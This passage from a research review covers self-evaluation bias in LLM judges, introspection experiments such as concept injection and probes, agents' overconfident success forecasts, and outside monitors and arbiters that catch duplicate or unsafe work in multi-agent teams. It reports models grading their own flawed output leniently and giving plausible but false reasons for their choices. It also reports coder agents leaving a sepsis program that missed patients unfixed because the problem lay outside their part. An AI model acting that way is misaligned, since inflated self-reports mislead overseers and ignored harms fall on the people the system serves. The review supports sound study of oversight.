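An agent may also have to grade its own work, for example to decide whether a draft is ready to submit. Models often score their own outputs higher than other models' outputs, but a good model's outputs may deserve the higher scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with independent "gold" judgements of the same answers.

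Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that when an LLM judge prefers its own wrong answer to a better one, it may be favouring itself, or the question may be too hard for it to tell which answer is right. To distinguish these cases, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asked it to choose again.

On a test of following instructions, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own worse answer an average 37.6% chance of being the better one. It gave other models' worse answers about 32.7%, so only 4.9 points could be self-preference. After this correction, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons. More of it remained in some larger models. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 points, though this figure comes from only 50 questions. These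 are older models, but the result fits Tsui's harder test. Both indicate that a model that can't solve a problem is often a poor judge of any answer to it.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so no judge could recognize its own writing style. The models then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale.

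Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. After these changes, the average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points. An analysis of all ten judges also found no significant preference overall, although individual judges varied a lot.

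Labels had a clearer effect. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on average when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did both. In another test, on research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered its feasibility score.

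The layout of a conversation can affect a model's judgment of its own work more than an explicit label does. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote patches for real software faults and rated whether each patch was correct. A patch that passed its tests had a 99% chance of being rated higher than one that failed when the model saw each patch in a fresh context, as part of a user's message. That chance fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in a follow-up turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

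The drop occurred mainly because models raised their ratings of incorrect patches. When models rated another model's patches in the same layouts, the figure stayed at 99%, so the layout alone can't explain the drop. The 99% also suggests that these patches were fairly easy to judge, and the effect may differ for harder ones.

In a related test on insecure code, telling a model that it had written a patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The shifts that Chae and colleagues found from labels were also less than half a point, so the two results may not conflict. An explicit label probably has a small effect that a large experiment can detect, while having just produced the work has a larger one. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce its leniency.

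A developer can avoid the effect of layout by having the model review its work in a fresh context. The reviewer will still have the same knowledge as the model that did the work, and may share its errors.

### A comparison with people

People can also judge an argument differently when they think it is someone else's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), participants solved reasoning problems and gave arguments for their answers. They then evaluated what they were told were other people's arguments, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong, so thinking the argument was someone else's made them more discerning as well as more critical.

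These percentages come from the main analysis, which excluded the participants who reported noticing the trick, about half of the total, according to Discover's article *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Those who noticed had tended to do well on the logic problems. Some of the others may not have paid much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

In both this study and Tsui's main experiment, the same content received more criticism when it seemed to come from someone else. But the participants had produced their own arguments, while Tsui inserted errors that the models had not made. The participants were also wrong about who had written the argument, whereas the models responded to role markers and to their position in the conversation. The similar behaviour does not show a common cause, since a lack of corrections in training data does not obviously explain how people reason.

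Tsui's harder test is a closer match because it used the models' own errors. Its success rate of 4.3% to 10.8% is not directly comparable with the 56% and 58% for people. Participants only had to reject an argument, and some of the arguments they rejected were valid, whereas Tsui counted a success only when the model reached the right answer.

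## What a model can learn by introspection

An agent that rereads its draft or runs a test checks something another reader could check just as well. Introspection would give it another source of evidence, because a model computes far more than it writes down. As it processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations in a series of stages called layers, and only the final result determines the next word. A model that could report accurately on its activations might reveal that a confident sentence was a guess, or that an instruction had not affected its behavior.

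### A strict test

A report about an internal state counts as introspection here only if a different state would have led to a different report, and an outsider who reads the same text could not produce an equally good one. Philosophers call this advantage over outsiders privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or from what you say.

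In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) explain why the first condition isn't enough. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the report depends on the state of their body, but anyone could have read the thermometer. The researchers therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method available to a third party that takes no more computation.

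They applied this test to a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one, regardless of the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models that read the same sentence.

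Several other kinds of report are easy to mistake for introspection. A statement of confidence may rest on how hard the task looks, which an outsider can also judge. Written reasoning is visible text, and it may omit whatever determined the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the first option was correct in every example question. Models then favoured the first option, but when asked why, they generally gave other reasons that sounded plausible. People in classic psychology experiments also confidently gave reasons that could not have caused their choices.

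### Whether a model predicts itself better than others do

An early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, compared a model's predictions of its own answers with another model's predictions of them. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as what the second character of their reply to a certain prompt would be. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. If only the examples mattered, GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well as Llama did.

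On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulated themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally reach "Fuji" and then pick out its second letter, "u". This would explain why the method failed for long outputs. The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, any better than by guessing the most common answer. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether a hint or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama.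 Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) points out that this comparison doesn't control for how similar the two models are. Llama may learn patterns like its own more easily than GPT-4o does, which would help it predict itself without introspection.

One study used 21 open models with no extra training. The researchers measured which of two sentences, differing in one grammatical feature, each model was more likely to produce. They then asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one of the same design that started its training from different random numbers.

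Song and colleagues found no such advantage. Once they accounted for how alike two models were, a model's answers were no more closely related to its own probabilities than to the other model's. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. The models did well on the grammar questions, so misunderstanding the questions does not explain the result. Both studies can be right, because only Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves.

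### Inserting a concept into a model's activations

A more direct test is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first released by Anthropic in 2025, describes such experiments. Lindsey recorded a model's activations after asking it to talk about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then added this difference to the model's activations, told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", and asked whether it detected one.

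A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it detected something, named the concept, and did so before it had otherwise mentioned the word. The last requirement excludes cases where the model reads its own output, notices that it keeps mentioning dust, for example, and infers the concept from that.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best choice of layer and injection strength. None of the standard Claude models claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, although that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Injecting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement can't explain its success.

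The model did much worse without the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it seemed to notice the injection in just 2 of 50 trials. An agent at work would rarely get a prompt that told it what to look for. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting a thought and then remarked that the ocean remained calm, when "ocean" was the injected concept.

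In another experiment, closer to ordinary self-monitoring, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on how strange the word looked.

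### What the model detects

Experiments in 2026 confirmed that some other models can detect injections, but also raised doubts about what the models are detecting. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced part of the process in the open model Gemma 3 27B. Some internal features respond to the injection and suppress others that would make the model answer "no". Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers.

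The ability to detect injections seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The training also seems to suppress the ability, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the part of the activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

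The modified model would be a poor alarm for rare problems. If 1 in 100 of its states were abnormal, only about 8% of its alarms would be genuine. The unmodified model gave no false alarms in the experiment but missed almost 90% of the injections.

Detecting a change is also easier than identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic*, found that two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, could detect that a concept had been injected without reliably identifying the concept.

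*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models were detecting a change to their activations or just an unusual situation. The researchers added trials that left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, yet they often labelled these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

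The same researchers re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did, so these results fail the strict test. Besides privileged access, Singh and colleagues ask for evidence that the model represents its own states as states, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number got too large. Such a rule might be adequate for an engineer who wants an alarm, and its reliability would matter more than whether it counts as introspection.

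Even when a small model correctly answers "yes" to a question about whether a thought was injected, it may not have detected the injection. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, injected concepts at 40 combinations of layer and strength. The injections pushed the models towards "yes" just as much on factual questions whose answer was "no" as on the question about injected thoughts.

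In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. The comparisons included runs with no change, random disturbances of similar impact, and an observer that saw only the visible output. None of the models answered better than chance. This seems to conflict with the positive results for Gemma, although the studies used different models, interventions and controls.

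The activations nevertheless contained the information. Ferrara trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, and it detected the alterations with 75% to 95.8% accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with a model's own answers on an easier task. OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences, and the researchers disturbed its activations during one of them. The model then had to identify that sentence. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

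When the disturbance came at the first layer, the model was right 89.6% of the time and the probe 99.1%. When it came a few layers later, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%, so a single test can badly misrepresent what a model can do. Even in an untrained network, a probe could identify the sentence 37.2% of the time. A strong disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace, and a model may be able to find it without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

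*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems fair, though it may not hold for long, because the best results on commercial models come from versions of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced, and nearly all the follow-up work used open models. Injected concepts are artificial, and a model that detects one may still be unable to report why it chose one bug to fix over another.

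### Training models to report on themselves

Training can improve self-reports considerably. When Ferrara trained a model to report the same class of alterations, the model detected new examples almost perfectly. However, it may have learned only this narrow skill.

More promisingly, a model can give accurate reports without being directly trained to do so. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One character might choose between washing machines according to random hidden weights on five attributes, such as noise and price. They never told the model the weights, but asked it in a separate context how much each attribute mattered.

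After 1,000 steps of training, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. An outsider who read only the question could not have known the weights, because they were random. The model may have been recalling stored knowledge about its preferences rather than observing itself as it chose, but its report would be useful either way.

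Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to recognize trustworthy reports without checking them against behaviour. They measured how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. This suggests the models with accurate reports used some of the same stored information for both tasks. The method requires access to a model's internals, and so far it has worked only in this narrow setting.

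### Forecasting success and failure

An agent that knew it was going to fail could hand the task over before wasting effort. Predicting failure doesn't require introspection, though. An agent may expect to fail because the bug report describes a difficult bug, and an outsider could conclude the same from the report.

An agent's forecasts can be accurate on average and still be useless for choosing between tasks. If an agent succeeds on 35% of its tasks and gives every task a 35% chance of success, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that they match its success rate, but they don't show which tasks will fail. The ability to distinguish successes from failures in advance is called discrimination. Researchers measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

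Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. The researchers then offered each model a series of nine paid jobs, about half of which it could do. It earned a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down more jobs and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting them and roughly broke even. The models' decisions made sense given their forecasts, so the main problem was overly optimistic forecasts.

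In a third experiment, ten models worked on longer programming tasks and gave a new forecast after each tool call. Barkan and colleagues expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only four of the ten models made final forecasts that discriminated significantly better than their first. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went along.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied somewhat newer models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate agent running on the same model made the forecasts, so it could read the worker's record but not the worker's internal states. The table gives the average forecasts.

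| Model | Actual success | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Halfway through | Three quarters of the way through | On reviewing the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The forecasts fell during the work by similar amounts whether the run ended in success or failure, so the drop may not reflect growing awareness of trouble. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more on the runs that succeeded. Only Gemini's forecasts clearly improved at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, with discrimination rising from 0.49 to 0.64. Confidence then jumped again when a reviewer saw a finished patch. For all three models, forecasts made before work began discriminated slightly better than these final reviews, though the differences could be due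 to chance.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered the forecasts for good and bad patches by almost the same amount, so subtracting a constant would have had the same benefit. With the other two models, it lowered the forecasts for bad patches more, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

Training on actual outcomes can correct much of the overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that did household tasks in a text-based simulation and was rewarded for accurately forecasting whether it would succeed. The typical gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent could recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling successful from failed attempts at the same task, which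 requires monitoring what it is currently doing. Knowing which tasks are hard for a model is useful, but an outsider could also learn this from a record of the model's past results.

### Why perfect introspection would not reveal duplication

Suppose a future model could report any of its activations with complete accuracy. It still could not use this ability alone to find out whether another agent was writing the same login tests. An agent's internal state, h, depends on three things:

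h = f(w, c, r),

where w is what the model learned in training, c is its context and r is any random choice made while it runs. All three can be the same for agent A whether agent B is writing the login tests or updating the documentation, so a perfect report of A's internal state would be the same too. Introspection is one of the internal steps that, by Chandy and Misra's result, cannot inform a process about what other processes are doing.

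Introspection could still help A use information it already has. If A has read a log entry listing B's task and has planned the same task anyway, its activations might contain a trace of the conflict. In the experiment by Rubin and colleagues, the probe was more accurate than the model, which shows that a model can contain information it fails to report. If A could find such traces, it might avoid some duplication, but only because B had written the entry and A had read it.

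### Predicting what copies will choose

An important exception is when B runs on the same model as A. Then w is the same for both, so what A knows about its own habits also applies to B. The earlier estimates of duplication needed the probability that an agent would choose each task. An agent can hardly learn this from its own single choice, but it might learn it by introspection.

In the earlier example of ten agents, an agent that had chosen the task that receives 60% of the choices could be almost certain that at least one other agent had chosen it too, but only if it knew that figure. If it wrongly believed the figure was 10%, it would put the chance at only 61%. Good self-knowledge would therefore make the estimate much more accurate.

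Binder and colleagues found some evidence that models can learn probabilities of this kind. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict that the second letter will be "a" 70% of the time. On a task like this, training Llama to predict itself reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, where 0 is perfect. Models trained to predict each other still had an average error of 21.3. The experiment by Atkinson and colleagues also suggests that a model can sometimes state preferences it has learned only from making choices.

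An agent's choice of task in a real project is much harder to predict than a single letter. The agent may read dozens of files and reason at length before it decides, and the self-predictions in Binder's study failed on long outputs. In the same study, training models to predict themselves did not clearly improve their coordination with copies of themselves. Those models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Kaddour and colleagues' forecasters also predicted agents running on the same model as themselves, and they greatly overestimated how often those agents would succeed. However, success depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the model's habits.

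Even if A could predict its own behavior perfectly, it would also need to know B's context to predict what it would do in B's place.

A simpler way to get the probabilities is to give the model the same prompt 100 times and count its choices. For a task that the model picks 60% of the time, the measured share would usually be within about 10 percentage points of the true figure. This takes more computing than asking the model once, but it works on any model and doesn't depend on the model describing itself accurately.

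However the agents learn the probabilities, they still need something that distinguishes one agent from another, such as a unique number, before they can divide the work.

### What the formal arguments rule out

Two well-known arguments appear to limit self-knowledge in general. One is Breuer's (1995) proof, in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result applies to classical and quantum systems, whether they change predictably or partly at random.

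The main idea resembles the argument about two runs in which an agent has the same local view. If the observer is only part of the system, two states of the system can differ outside the observer but be identical inside it, including in its record of its measurements.

A similar limit applies to a model's reports about its activations. In OLMo 3 32B, the activations at one position in one layer consist of 5,120 numbers of 16 bits each, or 81,920 bits. A single word chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so vast numbers of different internal states must lead to the same one-word report.

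Breuer's theorem is about distinguishing all states, which useful monitoring rarely requires. A fuel gauge can show how much fuel is left even though it is part of the car and cannot show the condition of every other part. Similarly, a model only has to separate two broad groups of states to detect an injected concept. The theorem also concerns present states, so it doesn't prevent a system from keeping an accurate record of something that happened inside it earlier.

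In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant contrast a person playing a video game, who is outside the game and could in principle model all of it, with an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold a complete and exact model of that world. If it tries to include itself, the model has to contain a model of the model, and so on. Standard theories of rational choice often assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly, but an embedded agent generally cannot have such a hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant present this as an open problem for those theories and do not claim to prove that partial self-models are useless.

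Self-prediction is also difficult because a prediction can change the behaviour it describes. If an agent predicts which of two tasks it will choose and then always chooses the other, its predictions will always be wrong, however much it knows about itself. This rules out accurate self-prediction only for agents that act against their own predictions. Another agent could correctly predict that it will pick the first task on a list while knowing very little else about itself.

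## What an outside observer can see

An agent needs outside information to find out what another agent is doing, however accurately it reports its own internal states. An outside observer, which may be a person, an ordinary program or another agent, can collect that information. Whether the observer notices a duplicate or an error depends on what it can see, when it sees it, and what it brings to the judgement.

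### Five differences in vantage point

Suppose agents A and B have each written tests for the same login page. A's tests also contain an error, because A treats 2100 as a leap year. An observer could differ from A in five ways, and each difference would help with a different failure.

| What differs | Failure it can remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access to several agents' work | No agent has the information to notice a duplicate | An observer that reads both sets of tests sees that they overlap |
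| Timing | The duplicate comes to light only after both agents have done the work | A check before B starts sends B to another task |
| A fresh context | An agent is lenient towards work it has just produced | A reviewer that did not write the tests rates them more strictly |
| A different model or method | The agent lacks the knowledge to recognize its error | A calendar program gives February 2100 only 28 days |
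| Responsibility for checking | Agents could look for a problem, but none of them does | One agent has the job of comparing all the tests |

An observer can have one of these advantages without the others. If a developer gives A's instructions and finished tests to a second copy of the model, the copy's only advantage is a fresh context. Like A, it can't tell whether B has written the same tests, because everything it reads comes from A, and A could have produced the same text if B had been updating the documentation instead. If the developer also gives the copy B's tests, it may spot the overlap at once, but only because it can now see B's work.

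Access to all the facts matters even when agents can talk to one another, because they can fail to combine what they know. In one experiment from its August 2026 post, Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, for example in a hiring decision. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, should have led the group to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Each group also had all the facts between its members, but after discussion and a vote, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups on the other models in only 17% to 36%.

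### Assigning work from a wider view

The Advisor in Zhang and colleagues' study of stateless agents differs from its Workers mainly in what it sees and when. The researchers used the same model for both so that a stronger Advisor could not explain any improvement. At the start of each round, the Advisor reads a summary of results from all lines of search and gives each of three Workers an experiment. Each Worker then makes three attempts. The summary separates ideas that worked as intended but didn't improve the score from attempts that failed because of a bug, so the Advisor doesn't give up on a good idea after one faulty attempt.

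To find out how much the assignments contributed, the researchers resumed several runs from saved states without giving the Workers their assignments. The Advisor still proposed experiments, but each Worker received only a general instruction to make an independent attempt. In one round of rewriting the XML library libexpat, the Advisor proposed three different jobs, only one of which was to build a decoder for the codes that stand for special characters. All three Workers built that decoder, and none improved on the starting score. Later in the libexpat run, two Workers submitted files that were identical except for one label. The other two runs had overlaps similar to the decoder case.

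The table shows the average progress from the saved states over the next 100 million tokens, with three runs in each condition. The kernel task was to make a small program finish in fewer processor cycles.

| Task and starting point | Progress with assignments | Progress without assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, earlier state | 25.7 cycles saved | 23.0 cycles saved |
| Kernel, later state | 27.0 cycles saved | 14.7 cycles saved |
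| libexpat, earlier state | 2.66 points gained | 0.42 points gained |
| libexpat, later state | 2.44 points gained | 1.16 points gained |

The first difference is about as large as the ordinary variation between runs, but the others are substantial and show the value of having an agent with a wide view assign the work. However, the results don't show that the Advisor can detect duplicates, because it never had to decide whether two pieces of work were the same. It sent the Workers to different jobs before they started, which a simple program could have done by assigning items from a list. The Advisor's wide view may also have helped it choose better experiments, which would raise the scores even if no Worker ever duplicated another's work. A test of detection would keep the assignments fixed and ask the Advisor to pick out the duplicates among the results.

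The Advisor used 0.24% of all tokens on the kernel task and 0.51% on libexpat, and accounted for between 1.2% and 2.3% of the money spent on models. The coordinator of a rival system, SwarmResearch, used 8.4% and 10.7% of the tokens on the same tasks. Much of the difference came from the coordinator's long-running conversation. On the kernel task, its average call contained about 99,000 input tokens, compared with about 8,000 at the start of a fresh session.

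Giving every agent the same wide view worked less well. When the Workers kept their assignments but could also read the full record of experiments and one another's current solutions, they made less progress on average in every comparison. One full-length kernel run with this arrangement ended at 1,336 cycles, where fewer is better, while three ordinary runs averaged 1,112. This was only one run, but the shorter tests also showed worse results with this arrangement. It therefore seems better to give the wide view to whoever divides the work than to all the agents doing it.

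### Making one agent responsible for the whole

Agents can also fail to look at a problem they have access to. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams of nine Claude agents, with one manager and eight coders. Each team had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on these patients, so the agents had to choose a compromise. The coders shared a workspace and could run the whole program, but the manager gave each of them only one part to write.

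With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

Reviewing the coders' work didn't reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were other coders, the manager or a dedicated group. This was true even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

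Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead had to make sure the finished program was safe and could change any file. Naming a lead was effective with three of the five models and gave mixed results with the other two. The most reliable remedy was to name a lead and also have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that responsibility can lapse at two points. A coder may never run the whole program and so never see that it misses patients, or the coder may see the problem and leave it because it lies outside the coder's task. To check this, they had a model read the record of each run and note whether any agent had tested the whole program on real data, seen harm to patients, and tried to fix the problem.

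Across all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams' programs did. After the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours, only 4 points of that difference remained. The same adjustment reduced the advantage of teams with a safety lead over ordinary teams from 26 points to 6. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random.

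The evidence was weaker on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender and had to limit misinformation. A safety lead alone raised the average safety score by 1.5 points, compared with 8.5 for the lead and the document together and 12.4 for a single agent. The three behaviours explained 16% of the single agent's advantage. Agents in ordinary teams noticed harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, so a lead may not help much when the problem is hard to notice.

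These experiments measured safety, not duplication, and used only Claude models. But duplication can go unnoticed in the same way, because every coder can finish its own part correctly while no one compares the parts. It therefore seems worth trying to assign one agent to look for duplicates. A senior title probably isn't enough. In Anthropic's game-building experiments, calling one agent the CEO and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference. The safety lead, by contrast, had a specific problem to look for and the authority to fix it.

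### An arbiter for duplicate findings

In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, 45 coordinating agents each had their own machine and the same prompt, and they reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent then decided whether each submitted vulnerability was valid and new rather than a duplicate.

The arbiter needs only the report and the code to decide whether a vulnerability is valid, and it can try to reproduce the attack. To decide whether the vulnerability is new, it also needs the earlier findings and must recognize a known flaw even when it is described differently. An agent that finds a vulnerability could make both judgements if it read everything on the forum, but the arbiter makes them for every submission and has no finding of its own to defend.

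The coordinating agents found 12 (57%) of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found with Mythos Preview. Neither group could have calculated this overlap from its own list alone.

An observer with both lists can also estimate how many vulnerabilities remain. About half of the coordinating agents' 266 findings, or 133, were in the core code where the independent agents had been told to look. If the independent agents' 21 findings were a random sample of the vulnerabilities there, the coordinating agents would have found 57% of the total. The total would be about 133 / 0.57, or 233. The true number is probably higher, because agents on the same model are likely to find the same easy vulnerabilities, which makes the lists overlap more than random samples would.

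The comparison is weak evidence about the arbiter itself. The coordinating agents used about four times as many tokens as the independent ones and could search more of the code. They also shared a forum, built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of vulnerability. Any of these differences could have affected the totals. Anthropic did not report a run without the arbiter, or how many duplicates the arbiter rejected or let through. The arbiter judged submissions only after an agent had done the work, so rejecting a duplicate kept the count accurate but did not prevent the wasted work.

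### Detecting a problem and acting on it

An observer must also report what it finds. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* with a monitoring program called iCORE-Audit. The program keeps one record of what agents do and another of what work remains and who is responsible for it. It links the two records to show the evidence for each change. Duplicate work is one of the faults it diagnoses. In one test task, three agents have to complete six items. An agent can waste a turn by completing an item that another has already finished, and the program can detect this duplication from the record of events.

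The researchers compared three conditions in runs with a small language model. Without a monitor, the agents scored an average of 0.356 out of 1 for correctly completing the required work. They scored the same with a monitor that saw both records but gave no feedback, which was by design, since a silent monitor can't affect the agents. When the monitor diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, they scored 0.667. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of acting on what the monitor sees.

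The faults a monitor could detect depended on which records it had. The researchers scored each monitor on recognizing two kinds of fault: work that agents had marked as done without evidence, and tasks that the wrong agent was doing. A score of 1 meant no misses and no false alarms. A monitor with only the record of events scored 0.952 on the first kind and 0 on the second. A monitor with only the record of remaining work scored 0 on the first and 1 on the second. A language model that read a summary of events scored 0.640 on the first and 0.031 on the second. The monitor with both records scored 1 on both.

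Those perfect scores come from a highly controlled setting. The agents chose from a list of ready-made actions, every item had a fixed name, and the program was given each agent's ability level in advance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not plant duplicates or score how well the program detected them. The experiment is good evidence that feedback helps, but very weak evidence about how well a monitor would recognize duplicates in a real project.

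*Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes a simple simulation in which 32 agents choose tasks from a shared pool and a program measures duplication from the log. Without coordination, the duplicate-work rate was 0.78, and the group completed only 2.33 different tasks per round. The program could identify every duplicate because the log identified each task. Language-model agents usually describe tasks in their own words, so an observer has to work out which descriptions refer to the same task.

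### Comparing work in pairs

An observer with access to all the work can look for duplicates in four steps:

1. Collect the description and the output of every task.
2. Compare the tasks in pairs and pick out those that look alike.
3. Test whether the work in each of these pairs is equivalent.
4. Find out whether anyone intended the repetition.

Task descriptions are available before the work starts, and outputs show what the agents did. The judge in Huang and colleagues' market-research experiment received both the allocator's task list and the text each worker produced. Both are useful because agents can end up doing the same research under different assignments or produce quite different reports from similar ones.

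Hephaestus is a framework for running several agents on one project. According to its *Task Deduplication*, before starting an agent, the software scores how similar the new task's description is in meaning to those of existing tasks. If the similarity is above 0.92, it marks the new task as a duplicate and doesn't create an agent for it. If the similarity is between 0.5 and 0.92, it records the tasks as related and lets the new one go ahead. The check adds about 100 to 200 milliseconds per task.

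A fixed threshold will miss some duplicate tasks and wrongly flag some distinct ones. In one example from the documentation, one agent proposes investigating how the administration module's interface works, and another proposes checking whether a new upload feature works with that module. Hephaestus treats these as the same investigation. But an agent could describe the interface perfectly without testing the upload feature, so cancelling the second task might leave a fault undiscovered.

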